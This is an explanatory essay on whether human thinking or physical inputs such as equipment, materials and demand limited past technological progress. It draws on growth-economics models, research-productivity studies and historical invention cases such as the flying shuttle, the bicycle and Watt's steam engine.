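# Whether human thinking or capital, materials and demand limited past technological progress

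## What it means for something to limit technological progress

Technological progress is the growth over time in what people can make and do with their tools, materials and methods. Researchers have to come up with something new and then test it. For this they need research capital, which includes instruments, buildings, materials and nowadays computing power. Somebody also has to pay for the work, and somebody has to want the result. Historians and economists disagree about which of these inputs limited the rate of progress in the past.

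One view is that human thinking limited past technological progress, so that technology advanced about as fast as people could choose problems, form ideas, work out designs, calculate and interpret results. These mental tasks make up researcher thinking, or cognition. The other view is that equipment, materials, money, demand and slow adoption limited progress as much as a shortage of thinking did, or more. AI has made the dispute matter in practice, because it takes over thinking more readily than building, waiting or buying.

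### Four stages, with a different limit at each

A new technology goes through roughly four stages: someone has the idea, someone makes it work, someone learns to produce it cheaply, and people adopt it. What limits progress can change from stage to stage, as gene editing shows. CRISPR, a technique for rewriting chosen genes in living cells, is based on part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists knew of this part from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could serve as a general editing tool. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the delay as a sign that the field lacked insight. That may be right, but genome sequencing also became far cheaper during part of those years, so better tools may have contributed to the discovery.

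To make the technique work safely in patients, researchers have to reach the right cells and avoid cutting the wrong gene. Even a cleverer team would have to wait for the results of each attempt, which can take weeks in cell cultures, months in animals and years in human trials.

If the treatment works but a laboratory has to remove, edit and return each patient's own cells, the thousandth patient costs nearly as much to treat as the first, and clean rooms, technicians and cheap materials run short. Regulators, insurers and hospitals are the next possible limit. Amodei thinks medicine does fairly well at this stage, since doctors generally use new drugs once they exist. He contrasts it with nuclear power and supersonic flight, which worked technically before regulation or public fear limited their use.

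The stages affect one another. Amodei argues that trials take a long time largely because most new drugs barely work, and detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. A better idea can therefore shorten a later stage that looks like pure waiting. The stages also don't always happen in order. A market need may start the search, and manufacturing problems may send engineers back to the design.

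The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use a coarser division into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers. Narayanan says each stage has its own speed limit.

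### The marginal test

Economists usually test whether an input limits progress by asking how much faster progress would go if that input rose by 10% and the others stayed fixed. The limiting factor is the input that gives the largest gain. Amodei gives the example of an air force, which needs both planes and pilots. Once it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots helps little. Economists express the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in a result for each 1% change in an input. If 10% more microscopes speed up a laboratory's work by 3%, the elasticity is about 0.3.

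Something can be necessary for technological progress without limiting it. Every invention needs somebody to think of it, and every laboratory needs electricity, but we can't infer from this how much 10% more thinking or electricity would add. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, gives an example from his own field, economics. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical regression would take him a lifetime by hand, but his computer does it in a minute. Economists now depend on such calculations, yet their understanding of the economy has advanced far more slowly than the speed of the arithmetic, so something else must be limiting it. The example also shows that thinking is made up of different tasks, some of which machines took over long ago.

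Several factors can limit progress at once, and in a well-run laboratory they should. A manager who noticed that another $100,000 of equipment would achieve more than another $100,000 of salaries would move money from salaries to equipment until an extra $100,000 achieved about as much on either. Jones derives from this that a small improvement in one input speeds up research in proportion to that input's share of spending. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research and development spending, according to American and OECD figures. So if equipment, buildings and materials all became 10% more productive, progress would speed up by a little over 3%, while a 10% gain in the productivity of research labour would speed it up by nearly 7%.

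Labour ranks first there, but not by enough to make the rest negligible. The rule holds only for small changes in things a manager can buy. It doesn't cover the growth rate of a cell culture or public demand for the finished product, because neither appears in a budget.

### Complements and substitutes

What happens after a large change depends on whether one input can stand in for another. Imagine a project that takes six months of thinking followed by six months of experiments, where neither can replace the other. Here is what happens if only the thinking gets faster:

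| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Overall pace | Gain from a further 10% in thinking speed | Gain from 10% faster experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 months | 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 2 times | 9 months | 1.33 | 3.1% | 6.5% |
| 10 times | 6.6 months | 1.82 | 0.8% | 9.0% |
| Unlimited | 6 months | 2 | None | 10% |

If thinking and experiments limit progress equally at first, speeding up thinking alone can never more than double the pace. Once thinking is ten times as fast, experiments are the limiting factor, and speeding up thinking further does almost nothing. Inputs that behave this way are called complements.

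By contrast, technicians and machines are substitutes in counting cells on microscope slides if each can do the whole job. If each counts one slide an hour, ten technicians and ten machines count 20 slides an hour. With 100 technicians and the same ten machines, the total is 110, and it keeps rising as long as the laboratory keeps hiring.

A case between these often causes confusion. Jones takes two equally weighted inputs, each starting at 1, and lets one grow without limit. If output is the harmonic average of the two, which is the arithmetic behind the twelve-month project, it approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If output is the geometric average (the square root of the two numbers multiplied together), it rises without limit, and a millionfold increase in one input multiplies output a thousandfold. Output is still zero if either input is zero, so both inputs are necessary, even though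 holding one fixed above zero does not cap output.

Economists measure this property with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 for the twelve-month project and 1 for the geometric average. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and output approaches a limit when only one of them increases. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. The elasticity probably varies by field, and so does the share of the work that is thinking. Jones expects extremely capable AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is mental, but perhaps only modestly in drug development, where much of the work is running experiments.

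### Two models of what held technology back

The writer Magnus Vinding reduces the dispute to two models at opposite ends of a spectrum. In the single-bottleneck model, individual human cognition is by far the main driver of technological progress and by far the main constraint on it. Once machines surpass people at enough mental tasks, that bottleneck disappears, and the economy might double in months or weeks. In the many-bottlenecks model, cognition matters a great deal, but so do energy, manufacturing and specialised hardware. In this model, the tools people already have largely determine which tools they can build next, and better software brings continued but not explosive growth.

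The mathematician I. J. Good gave the single-bottleneck view its classic form in 1965, in a passage that appears in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human intellectually could design still better machines, since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities". Critics of the argument object that building the machines takes more than designing them. Vinding places Good near the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the novelist Vernor Vinge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Anna Salamon, who both write on the risks of AI. Those he places near the many-bottlenecks end include the software engineer Ramez Naam, the futurist Max More, the forecaster Theodore Modis, the writer Tim Tyler, the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher François Chollet.

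The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler don't fit well at either end. Both doubt that a single self-improving system will take off by itself, but they think AI is quite likely to bring explosive growth through a whole economy of AI systems. These views are consistent, because even if thinking is only one bottleneck among many, growth could still accelerate if AI also helped to expand mines, factories and power stations.

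Vinding favours the model with many bottlenecks. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, he grants for the sake of argument that human programmers are the main obstacle to better AI, then imagines a million times as many agents writing software. He argues that hardware production and energy would soon become the obstacles. He also notes that if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive no faster and power stations would supply no more energy. These points are sound, but he doesn't quantify them. "Soon" might mean after the pace doubles or after it increases a hundredfold, and the two models differ on exactly this point.

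He observes that removing combustion engines or telecommunications from the world of 1950 would have sent growth into reverse. That makes them necessary, but being necessary is not enough to pass the marginal test. He also points out that human brains are no bigger than they were 20,000 years ago, so tools and culture must account for the progress since. But the number of people has grown thousands of times over. His argument is therefore evidence against rising individual ability as the cause, but the cause could still be growth in the total amount of thinking.

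Amodei finds it implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, and equally implausible that it would add very little. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence," meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period. The things he lists that can limit what intelligence achieves include the speed of the physical world, missing data, the unpredictability of complex systems, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have many ingenious theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them.

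The length of the period matters because the other factors stay fixed only in the short run. Given time, clever people can design a bigger accelerator or replace an animal experiment with one on cells. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many obstacles in this way, and guesses that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one.

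### Why the answer matters, and what the evidence can measure

Machines that think would remove the limit on technological progress if that limit was human thinking, but not if it was capital, materials or demand. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the current disagreement about AI and growth to this question. Many people who build AI expect large economic effects within decades or even years. The growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, whose work Coey discusses, project output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes the difference largely to how seriously economists take weak links, which are tasks that are all needed, so the scarcest one limits total output.

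Even clear evidence that thinking was the main limit would not establish how much faster progress could be. If thinking took up nine months of a twelve-month project, making it instantaneous would make the project four times as fast. For a twelvefold speedup, thinking would have to take up eleven months.

Hardly anyone has ever recorded how much thinking people did, so historical data count researchers, or simply people, instead. Research labour includes a lot of manual work, such as building apparatus, preparing samples and looking after animals, and the two-thirds of research spending that goes to labour pays for this work as well as for thinking. Population is an even broader measure, because a larger population contains more potential inventors but also more customers, more workers to make equipment, and more room for people to specialise. If populous societies invent faster, the reason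 could therefore be that thinking limited progress or that capital, materials and demand did.

Amodei's imagined AI would also be more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields, think 10 to 100 times as fast as a human, and run in millions of copies. Past growth in research mostly meant more people of ordinary ability, who could do physical work as well as think. An estimate of what 10% more researchers add to progress is therefore roughly an upper bound on what 10% more thinking of the same quality would have added without the extra physical work.

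## Evidence that more researchers produce more progress

The most precise argument that human thinking limited technological progress comes from growth economics. Since about 1990, the field's main models have treated new technology as something researchers make. They use an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of new ideas based on research inputs and existing knowledge. In the two best-known versions, people are the only research input.

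### The formulas of Romer and Jones

The economist Paul Romer published the first version in 1990 and later won a Nobel prize for this work:

new ideas per year = δ × H × A

H is the number of researchers, weighted by their skill, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is. A, the stock of existing ideas, appears on the right because researchers build on what others have found. They can all use an idea such as the germ theory of disease at once, whereas they have to take turns with a microscope.

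Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × H. In Romer's model, output grows at the same rate, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady percentage growth forever, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate.

That last prediction failed. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million in 1987, but growth in income per person showed nothing like a fivefold rise. In 1995 Chad Jones, whose forecasts with Christopher Tonetti came up earlier, amended the formula:

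new ideas per year = δ × H × A^φ

The exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps researchers make new discoveries. When φ is 1, the formula is the same as Romer's. Between 0 and 1, knowledge makes each researcher more productive, but less than in proportion. At 0, knowledge has no effect, and below 0 it makes each researcher less productive because earlier discoveries have used up the easy ones.

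The growth rate is now δ × H divided by A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as ideas accumulate, so the number of researchers has to grow too to keep the growth rate steady. Suppose φ is 0 and a team adds 20 ideas a year. That is 2% growth when the world has 1,000 ideas, but only 1% when it has 2,000. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, shows that in general the growth rate of ideas settles at the growth rate of researchers divided by (1 − φ).

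| φ | Yearly growth in researchers needed for 2% growth in ideas | Time for the number of researchers to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Never has to |
| 0.5 | 1% | 70 years |
| 0 | 2% | 35 years |
| −2 | 6% | 12 years |

If Jones is right, growth fades once the number of researchers stops rising, which is a strong form of the view that people limit progress. But both formulas assume that people are the scarce input, because neither has a term for laboratories, materials or money. Fitting them to data can therefore show how progress varies with the number of researchers, but not whether more microscopes would have helped more.

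### A million years of population growth

No one counted researchers for most of history, so Kremer used total population instead. He assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many other people there are, which makes the growth rate of technology proportional to population. He also assumed, following Malthus, that technology limits how many people the land can feed. Together, these assumptions imply that a larger population should grow at a higher percentage rate.

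Until recently, the world's population grew faster as it got larger. It grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then to the year 1, by 0.07% a year up to 1600, and by 2% a year in the 1960s. Across 37 periods starting a million years ago, each extra billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more annual growth. The early figures are archaeologists' estimates and could be badly wrong, but Kremer got similar results using only the years after 200 BC, and population was also a significant predictor of growth in three other sets of estimates. The pattern weakened after the 1960s as richer families had fewer children, which a fuller version of his model allows for.

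Growth since the Second World War is evidence against the idea that technology would have accelerated by building on itself, whatever the population. Kremer calculates that φ would then have to be about 4, so that each doubling of technology made its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the war, but its growth rate did not rise eightfold.

He also found a natural experiment, an accident of history that changed one factor and left others roughly unchanged. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several populations off from one another. If more people means more invention, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology when European ships reconnected them.

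| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

Larger regions had more advanced technology. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the population died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated it. Kremer puts the probability that the four inhabited regions would rank in the same order by size and technology by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

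The sizes of the gaps fit less well. When Kremer set his simplest model to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of his figure for the actual density.

### More minds, more customers and more hands

Larger populations may make more progress for reasons other than having more minds, since they also have more customers, workers and specialisation. Kremer mentions growth models in which total research rises faster than population because the market is larger. A later section discusses this effect.

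His own estimates are consistent with this. Combining the long record with modern growth rates, he puts φ at about 0.4 and the elasticity of new ideas with respect to population at about 1.2, so 10% more people would produce roughly 12% more new ideas. If people worked independently, 10% more of them would produce 10% more ideas, or less than that if they duplicated one another's work. The extra could come from markets or specialisation. But the estimate of 1.2 rests on rough assumptions about growth and the value of land, so I wouldn't put much weight on the difference between 1 and 1.2.

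A more basic difficulty is that world population figures can't show whether a shortage of thinkers or of goods limited invention. In Kremer's simple model, extra food soon leads to extra people, so income per person stays constant and total output rises in proportion to population. Suppose that inventions came from spending a fixed share of output on materials and equipment, and that the number of thinkers made no difference. Kremer notes that a research formula of this kind fits within his framework. It predicts the same population path as a formula with φ = 0 in which only the number of people matters.

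The isolated regions provide slightly better evidence. Tasmanian hunter-gatherers had no laboratories to equip and hardly any market for inventions, so the number of people who could invent, teach and remember techniques seems a reasonable explanation for their limited technology. Their loss of bone tools suggests that larger populations had an advantage partly because they preserved existing knowledge better. But larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants, animals and ores, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these resources from the effect of population.

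Populous countries did not always invent more. Kremer cites India and China as places where low incomes may have made each person less inventive. In his model, population growth from an outside cause would slow technological progress only if a person's chance of inventing rose faster than the cube of income, which he considers a demanding condition. Over shorter periods, he expects institutions to matter more than population size. He also allows in a footnote that, since the Second World War, inputs that only one person can use at a time may have replaced invention as the main constraint on growth.

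### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Chad Jones and colleagues (2020) used modern records to compare research effort, rather than population, with progress in particular industries, products and firms. They divided the growth rate of a measure of technology by the effective number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. If Romer's formula were right, this ratio would stay constant.

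Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, or growth of roughly 35% a year. That growth rate held for decades, while the research effort behind it multiplied by 18. An article in the magazine Asterisk sets out the figures, dating the rise in effort to 1971–2014 and putting the fall in research productivity at about 7% a year. Taken at face value, this means that the research effort of 1971 would have raised the density of 2014's chips by only about 2% a year.

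The pattern in farming is similar. Yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. For the whole US economy, research effort has risen about 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

These results fit Jones's formula with φ well below 1. They don't establish that progress depends on adding researchers, though people often take them as proof that it does. When effort rises and growth stays flat, growth might have collapsed without the extra researchers, or they might have added little because something else was holding progress back.

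Estimates of how much harder ideas have become to find also depend on how progress is measured. Equitable Growth's short commentary *Should-Read* questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. By that benchmark, going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts as the same progress as going from a billion to two billion, so an engineer can add far more transistors than a predecessor did and still count as less productive.

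Part of the decline in research productivity may come from the researchers themselves. Benjamin Jones (2009) found that as knowledge accumulates, inventors make their first invention later in life and work in larger teams. This suggests that thinking limits progress, since people need longer to learn what is already known. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue instead that average research productivity falls for a time as more workers choose research over production. If so, the number of researchers has grown faster than the supply of good thinking.

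### Research effort is a sum of money

Bloom and colleagues measured the research effort behind Moore's Law by dividing research and development spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, rather than by counting researchers. By this method, a laboratory that spends $10 million on 100 scientists at $100,000 each has 100 effective researchers, and so does one that spends $4 million on 40 scientists and $6 million on machines.

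The 18-fold rise could therefore mean 18 times as many engineers, or many fewer than that with much more expensive equipment. A footnote in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that the measure includes capital as well as labour. The blog Nintil adds that much semiconductor research spending is plausibly on capital. Nintil found the same decline after adjusting the spending for consumer prices instead of wages, so the choice of wage doesn't explain the decline. But this adjustment doesn't separate spending on people from spending on machines.

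Across the whole economy, the number of full-time researchers rose in much the same way as research spending, so the growth in effort included a great many people. But if people and equipment grew together, their combined growth can't show which of them was scarce. Even a perfect breakdown of the spending would show only what laboratories bought, and a sensible laboratory buys both. Some economists have proposed that researchers and research equipment are complements and that a decline in equipment made ideas harder to find.

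### Patents per research dollar

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) challenge on different grounds Bloom and colleagues' conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find. Ideas might be as easy to find as ever but contribute less to growth, or something unrelated might be slowing growth. Dividing economic growth by research effort doesn't separate these possibilities from a decline in researchers' ability to find ideas. They also point out that this approach can always fit the data, because one can choose a new exponent for each industry and period.

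They therefore studied the step from research spending to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth. Their data cover private non-farm US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021, matched to their patents. Research spending rose about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same puzzle seen elsewhere.

They found no general decline in the first step. Patents per dollar of research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Within a given firm, 10% more research spending went with about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and 4.6% more by the 2010s. Returns still diminished, but less than before.

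They also tested whether the average firm produced fewer patents over time, after accounting for its research inputs. They ran 18 versions of this test, using different measures of patents and inputs, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. But one of those two is the most direct version, which compares ordinary patents with research spending. Among stock-market-listed firms, patents per dollar were also lower at the end of the period than at the start.

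The second step held up as well. A firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster around 1980 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. But the growth in sales per worker that was not accounted for by patents or by firms' size and age rose until the early 1990s, then fell steadily until it was back near its level of the late 1970s. Part of the peak reflects a change in the data, because the census of finance firms only became available in 1992.

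These findings contradict Bloom and colleagues less than the titles of the two papers suggest. A constant number of patents per dollar means that a given effort produces a constant number of new ideas. This is the φ = 0 case in Jones's formula, in which growth slows unless effort keeps rising. The disagreement depends on whether a typical patent adds a fixed amount to technology or a fixed percentage. If it added a fixed percentage, steady patents per dollar would seriously undermine the claim that ideas are getting harder to find.

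Fort and colleagues' breakdown of sales growth doesn't favour the percentage view. Patents account for between 1 and 4 percentage points of patenting firms' sales growth in each five-year period, with no upward trend, although research spending roughly tripled. They acknowledge the puzzle and respond that their method can't detect an indefinite rise in each firm's patent growth, that a firm's ideas may help other firms in ways its own patents don't reflect, and that American firms increasingly manufacture abroad, where the data don't capture their sales. They also report that the total US stock of patents has been growing faster, which is some evidence against the view that the flow of ideas is drying up.

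### What a patent count can show

Patents are a more direct sign of invention than economic growth is, because each one covers an idea that an examiner accepted as new and the owner thought worth protecting. But firms keep many inventions secret, patents differ enormously in value, and changes in the law can raise the number of patents without any change in the ideas. Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones and could be getting harder to find.

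To account for quality, they also counted breakthrough patents and citations from other firms' patents. They call a patent a breakthrough if it scores in the top 5% for differing in wording from earlier patents while resembling later ones. Both counts, per research dollar, were higher at the end of the period than at the start. Breakthroughs surged with personal computers and the internet, collapsed and then began to recover, so the comparison depends a good deal on the end date.

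Manufacturers' share of breakthroughs fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, and firms in information, management and professional services replaced them as the main source. Some of the rise in patents per dollar may therefore reflect a move towards work such as software, which needs less physical testing. This shift can't explain the whole rise, because the link between spending and patents also grew stronger within individual firms.

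None of this evidence separates the effect of thinking from the effect of equipment, because research spending pays for both. Fort and colleagues also measured effort by payroll, including payroll at research laboratories alone, which excludes spending on equipment. But a firm that hires more researchers usually buys more equipment for them, so either could have contributed to the extra patents.

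If firms are still producing ideas, something after invention may be slowing growth. Asterisk gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy, perhaps because they haven't heard of them or find them risky. Crop yields would then stagnate even though plant breeders had developed better seeds. The Economic Innovation Group, which employs one of the paper's authors, suggests that growth may have slowed because ideas spread more slowly between firms, the labour supply grows more slowly and established companies use political influence against rivals. It concludes that millions of AI researchers might not bring a productivity boom by themselves. Fort and colleagues did not test these causes.

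Asterisk also cites a result from an earlier draft of their paper, that the average patent's stock-market value has fallen, and argues that markets now reward inventors less. The fall could also mean that the average patent is less useful, which would support Bloom and colleagues.

Weak markets could explain slow growth in the economy as a whole, and perhaps in crop yields measured in farmers' fields. They are a much less convincing explanation for Moore's Law, because the number of transistors on a chip doesn't depend on how quickly customers learn to use it. For chips, 18 times the effort produced the same rate of improvement in the product itself.

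## Inventions that came late and inventions made several times at once

National totals for research spending combine spending on thinking and on equipment, but the history of a single invention can sometimes separate the two. If the materials had existed for centuries and people would have bought the product, yet nobody made it, a lack of thinking probably held it back. If several people made it independently soon after a new material or tool appeared, the lack of that material or tool had probably held it back.

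Jason Crawford, who writes the history blog The Roots of Progress, discusses how to judge whether an invention came late in *Epistemic standards for "Why did it take so long to invent X?"* Anyone who claims that an invention could have come much earlier has to check every part, material and manufacturing process it needed, because the lack of even a minor one can delay it. The earlier version also has to be good enough to use. Hero of Alexandria described a small device that spun on jets of steam, and people sometimes call it an ancient steam engine, but by one estimate James Watt's engine produced 250,000 times as much torque.

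Crawford isn't surprised when a product appears a decade or more after a key technology it depends on, or two or three decades after the scientific discovery behind it. Inventors need time to hear of the advance, raise money and experiment. He thinks invention depends partly on chance and is more likely when a problem is pressing and many educated people are free to work on it. A long gap may therefore mean that few people were trying, even if the problem was easy.

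### The flying shuttle

On a traditional loom, the weaver raised every other lengthwise thread and passed a shuttle carrying the crosswise thread from hand to hand through the gap. In 1733 John Kay of Lancashire added a wooden box on each side to catch the shuttle, and a string with a handle to jerk it across quickly. In *Is innovation in human nature*, the economic historian Anton Howes gives this as his favourite example of an invention that came late. Kay needed only wood and string, wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages, and weavers had worked the old way for some 5,000 years.

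Howes concludes that they had never thought to look for an improvement. He thinks people pick up the habit of innovating from other innovators, and that most people in history never met one. He noticed something similar at a conference where name tags kept flipping to their blank side. Out of hundreds of people, only one had thought to write their name on both sides.

Howes says that Kay had no special skill, but according to Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industrial history, Kay had trained briefly with a maker of reeds, the comb-like frames that separate a loom's threads. He had also invented a better reed around 1726 and patented a machine for twisting reed twine in 1730. The better reed may have helped with the flying shuttle, since a fast shuttle slides along the reed. Kay was therefore more of a specialist than Howes suggests, although his earlier inventions fit the idea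 that inventing is a habit. The story that a mob nearly killed him is probably a 19th-century tale, according to Wikipedia's *John Kay (flying shuttle)*.

Demand is harder to rule out. The shuttle roughly doubled how much a weaver could produce, but yarn still came from hand spinners, and a weaver short of yarn has little use for a faster loom. Yet competitors copied the shuttle almost at once, decades before the spinning jenny, so it was evidently worth having even without the jenny.

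That leaves the flying shuttle as a good case of scarce thinking. There were millions of weavers, and the solution was easy once someone looked for it, but they lacked the habit of treating the loom as a problem to solve. This counts against the assumption in Kremer's study of population and technology that everyone has the same chance of inventing something.

### The bicycle

Inventors had been describing human-powered vehicles since the early 1400s, but Crawford (2019) found that for centuries they modelled them on the carriage. These vehicles had four wheels, often carried more than one person, and were presumably too heavy to be practical, although one did travel the dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. In 1817 the German baron Karl von Drais, whose own first attempts also had four wheels, built a two-wheeler. The rider sat astride it, pushed off the ground with his feet and could reach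 12 miles an hour. Crawford attributes the delay to earlier inventors copying the horse and carriage instead of the horse and rider.

Drais's machine was made of wood with iron tyres, both ancient technologies, but it also reportedly had brass ball bearings, as a reader pointed out after Crawford published his analysis. The bearings were much newer and may have been essential to reduce friction, so the delay may not have been a failure of imagination.

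Bad roads could be another explanation. Crawford largely dismisses this, because people can ride on dirt and pavements, and roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for better ones. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, argues that the machine was too heavy and that there weren't yet enough hard roads. Rough roads are a bigger problem for a heavy vehicle without rubber tyres. Demand was also weak. The machines were a fad in 1818–19, then fell out of favour because of injuries and complaints from pedestrians.

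A bicycle that most people could ride took nearly 70 more years. By the 1860s French makers were fixing pedals directly to the front wheel. Each turn of the pedals turned the wheel only once, so makers built bigger wheels to go faster. This led, around 1870, to the penny-farthing, which could throw its rider over the handlebars. John Starley's successful model of 1885 drove the wheel through a chain, and inflatable tyres followed in 1888. Crawford thinks a commercially successful bicycle probably needed those tyres, as well as advanced metalworking to make light, precise chains at an acceptable price.

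So a shortage of thinking may explain much of the wait before 1817, but materials and trial and error mattered more afterwards. Crawford looks for a deeper cause in wealth and culture, because a poor society has few people with Drais's free time and few customers for a machine that was at first mostly a hobby. Crawford later called the flying shuttle a more compelling case, because its usefulness to a major industry should have been obvious.

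### The wheeled suitcase

People often joke that humans reached the Moon before they put wheels on suitcases. In RNZ's *How good ideas are ignored in an economy built for men* (2021), the Swedish journalist Katrine Marçal asks seriously why nobody combined the two until the 1970s, even though the wheel is 5,000 years old and modern suitcases date from the 1800s.

People designed rolling luggage well before the 1970s, but these early designs did not catch on. Louis Ransom, an American artist, patented a trunk that could be rolled like a barrel in 1867, according to Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024). Smithsonian magazine's *The History of the Humble Suitcase* mentions patents for a wheeled trunk in 1887 and a wheeled suitcase in 1945. Nebbs's *Why did it take until the 1970s for wheeled luggage to appear* adds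 designs from 1925, 1947 and 1949.

Rich travellers had porters, but airline passengers, whose numbers grew from 17 million in 1949 to 172 million in 1969, often had to carry their own bags through large terminals. In his 1970 patent application, Bernard Sadow gave this as the reason for his wheeled case, which finally attracted wide interest. Marçal blames ideas about gender for the delay. The Hagley Museum agrees that men thought it manly to carry their own bags, and adds that manufacturers found a new market when more women began to travel alone.

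Poor design played a part too. The inventors of the 1949 model complained that earlier ones were awkward to steer and could injure people when they hit obstacles. Sadow's was top-heavy. The airline pilot Robert Plath invented the now familiar version, with wheels on the short side and a telescoping handle, in the late 1980s. The suitcase still doesn't belong on a list of ideas nobody had, and other inventions on such lists may also have been tried earlier, because failed products leave few traces outside patent records.

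### Watt's condenser and Wilkinson's boring machine

Sometimes an idea clearly came before the means to carry it out. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 filled a cylinder with steam and then sprayed in cold water to condense it, so that air pressure drove the piston into the vacuum. Heating and cooling the same cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of fuel. In 1765 Watt realised that the steam could condense in a separate vessel, which would stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

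The 53 years between the two engines suggest that insight was scarce, since a condenser is little more than another vessel with a pipe and a pump. But most of Newcomen's engines pumped water out of coal mines, where fuel was cheap, so saving it brought only a modest reward.

Another 11 years passed before Watt's engine went into commercial use in 1776. Newcomen had sealed the gap around his piston with a layer of water, but in Watt's engine the water would have cooled the cylinder. Watt's piston had to fit closely, and the boring mills of the time couldn't make a large cylinder round enough. Their cutting tool sat on the end of a long bar and followed the unevenness of the casting. Watt tried stuffing the gap with rags, cork and old hats.

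The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a more accurate way of boring cannon in 1774, and soon afterwards built a machine for boring cylinders, with a stiff bar supported at both ends. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that one 50-inch cylinder was off by no more than the thickness of an old shilling at any point, which is roughly a twentieth of an inch, or 0.1% of the diameter.

More thinking about condensers would hardly have helped Watt in those years, though better ideas for boring machines might have. Lack of money also delayed him. He spent much of the time surveying canals to earn a living, and his first backer went bankrupt.

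### Babbage's engines

The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing his Difference Engine, a machine to calculate and print mathematical tables, in the early 1820s. The British government paid for the work until his engineer, Joseph Clement, stopped in 1833 after a dispute over money. The government abandoned the project in 1842, having spent about £17,000. A common explanation for the failure was that Victorian workshops couldn't make the parts precisely enough.

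The Science Museum in London tested this by building Difference Engine No. 2, a simpler machine that Babbage designed in the late 1840s. The builders used modern machine tools but kept to the precision of Clement's surviving parts, about two thousandths of an inch. The calculating section, which has about 4,000 parts, worked in 1991, and the printer followed about a decade later.

So a lack of precision probably didn't stop Babbage. But the museum's machine doesn't show that he could have afforded the engine, because modern tools make identical parts cheaply, while Clement's workshop had to finish them by hand. Better evidence comes from Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who read about Babbage's work and completed a smaller difference engine in 1853. It worked, but they sold only two engines, which suggests there was also little demand.

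This does not settle whether Babbage could have built his Analytical Engine, a much larger design for a general-purpose computer. Crawford believes the technology of the day made it impossible, and argues that mechanical and electromechanical computers were too slow to matter. ENIAC, the electronic computer completed in 1945, multiplied over 2,000 times as fast as its electromechanical predecessor, the Harvard Mark I. He is confident that a practical computer could not have come before the vacuum tube amplifier of 1907, but allows that perhaps only an insight was missing in the decades after that.

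### Counting simultaneous inventions

If missing ingredients usually held inventions back, several people should often have made the same invention at about the same time. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases in science and technology. The sociologist Robert Merton had collected 261 by 1961, and noted that scholars had repeatedly discovered multiple discovery itself. The lists show that multiple discovery happens, but not how often, because they leave out inventions with a single inventor.

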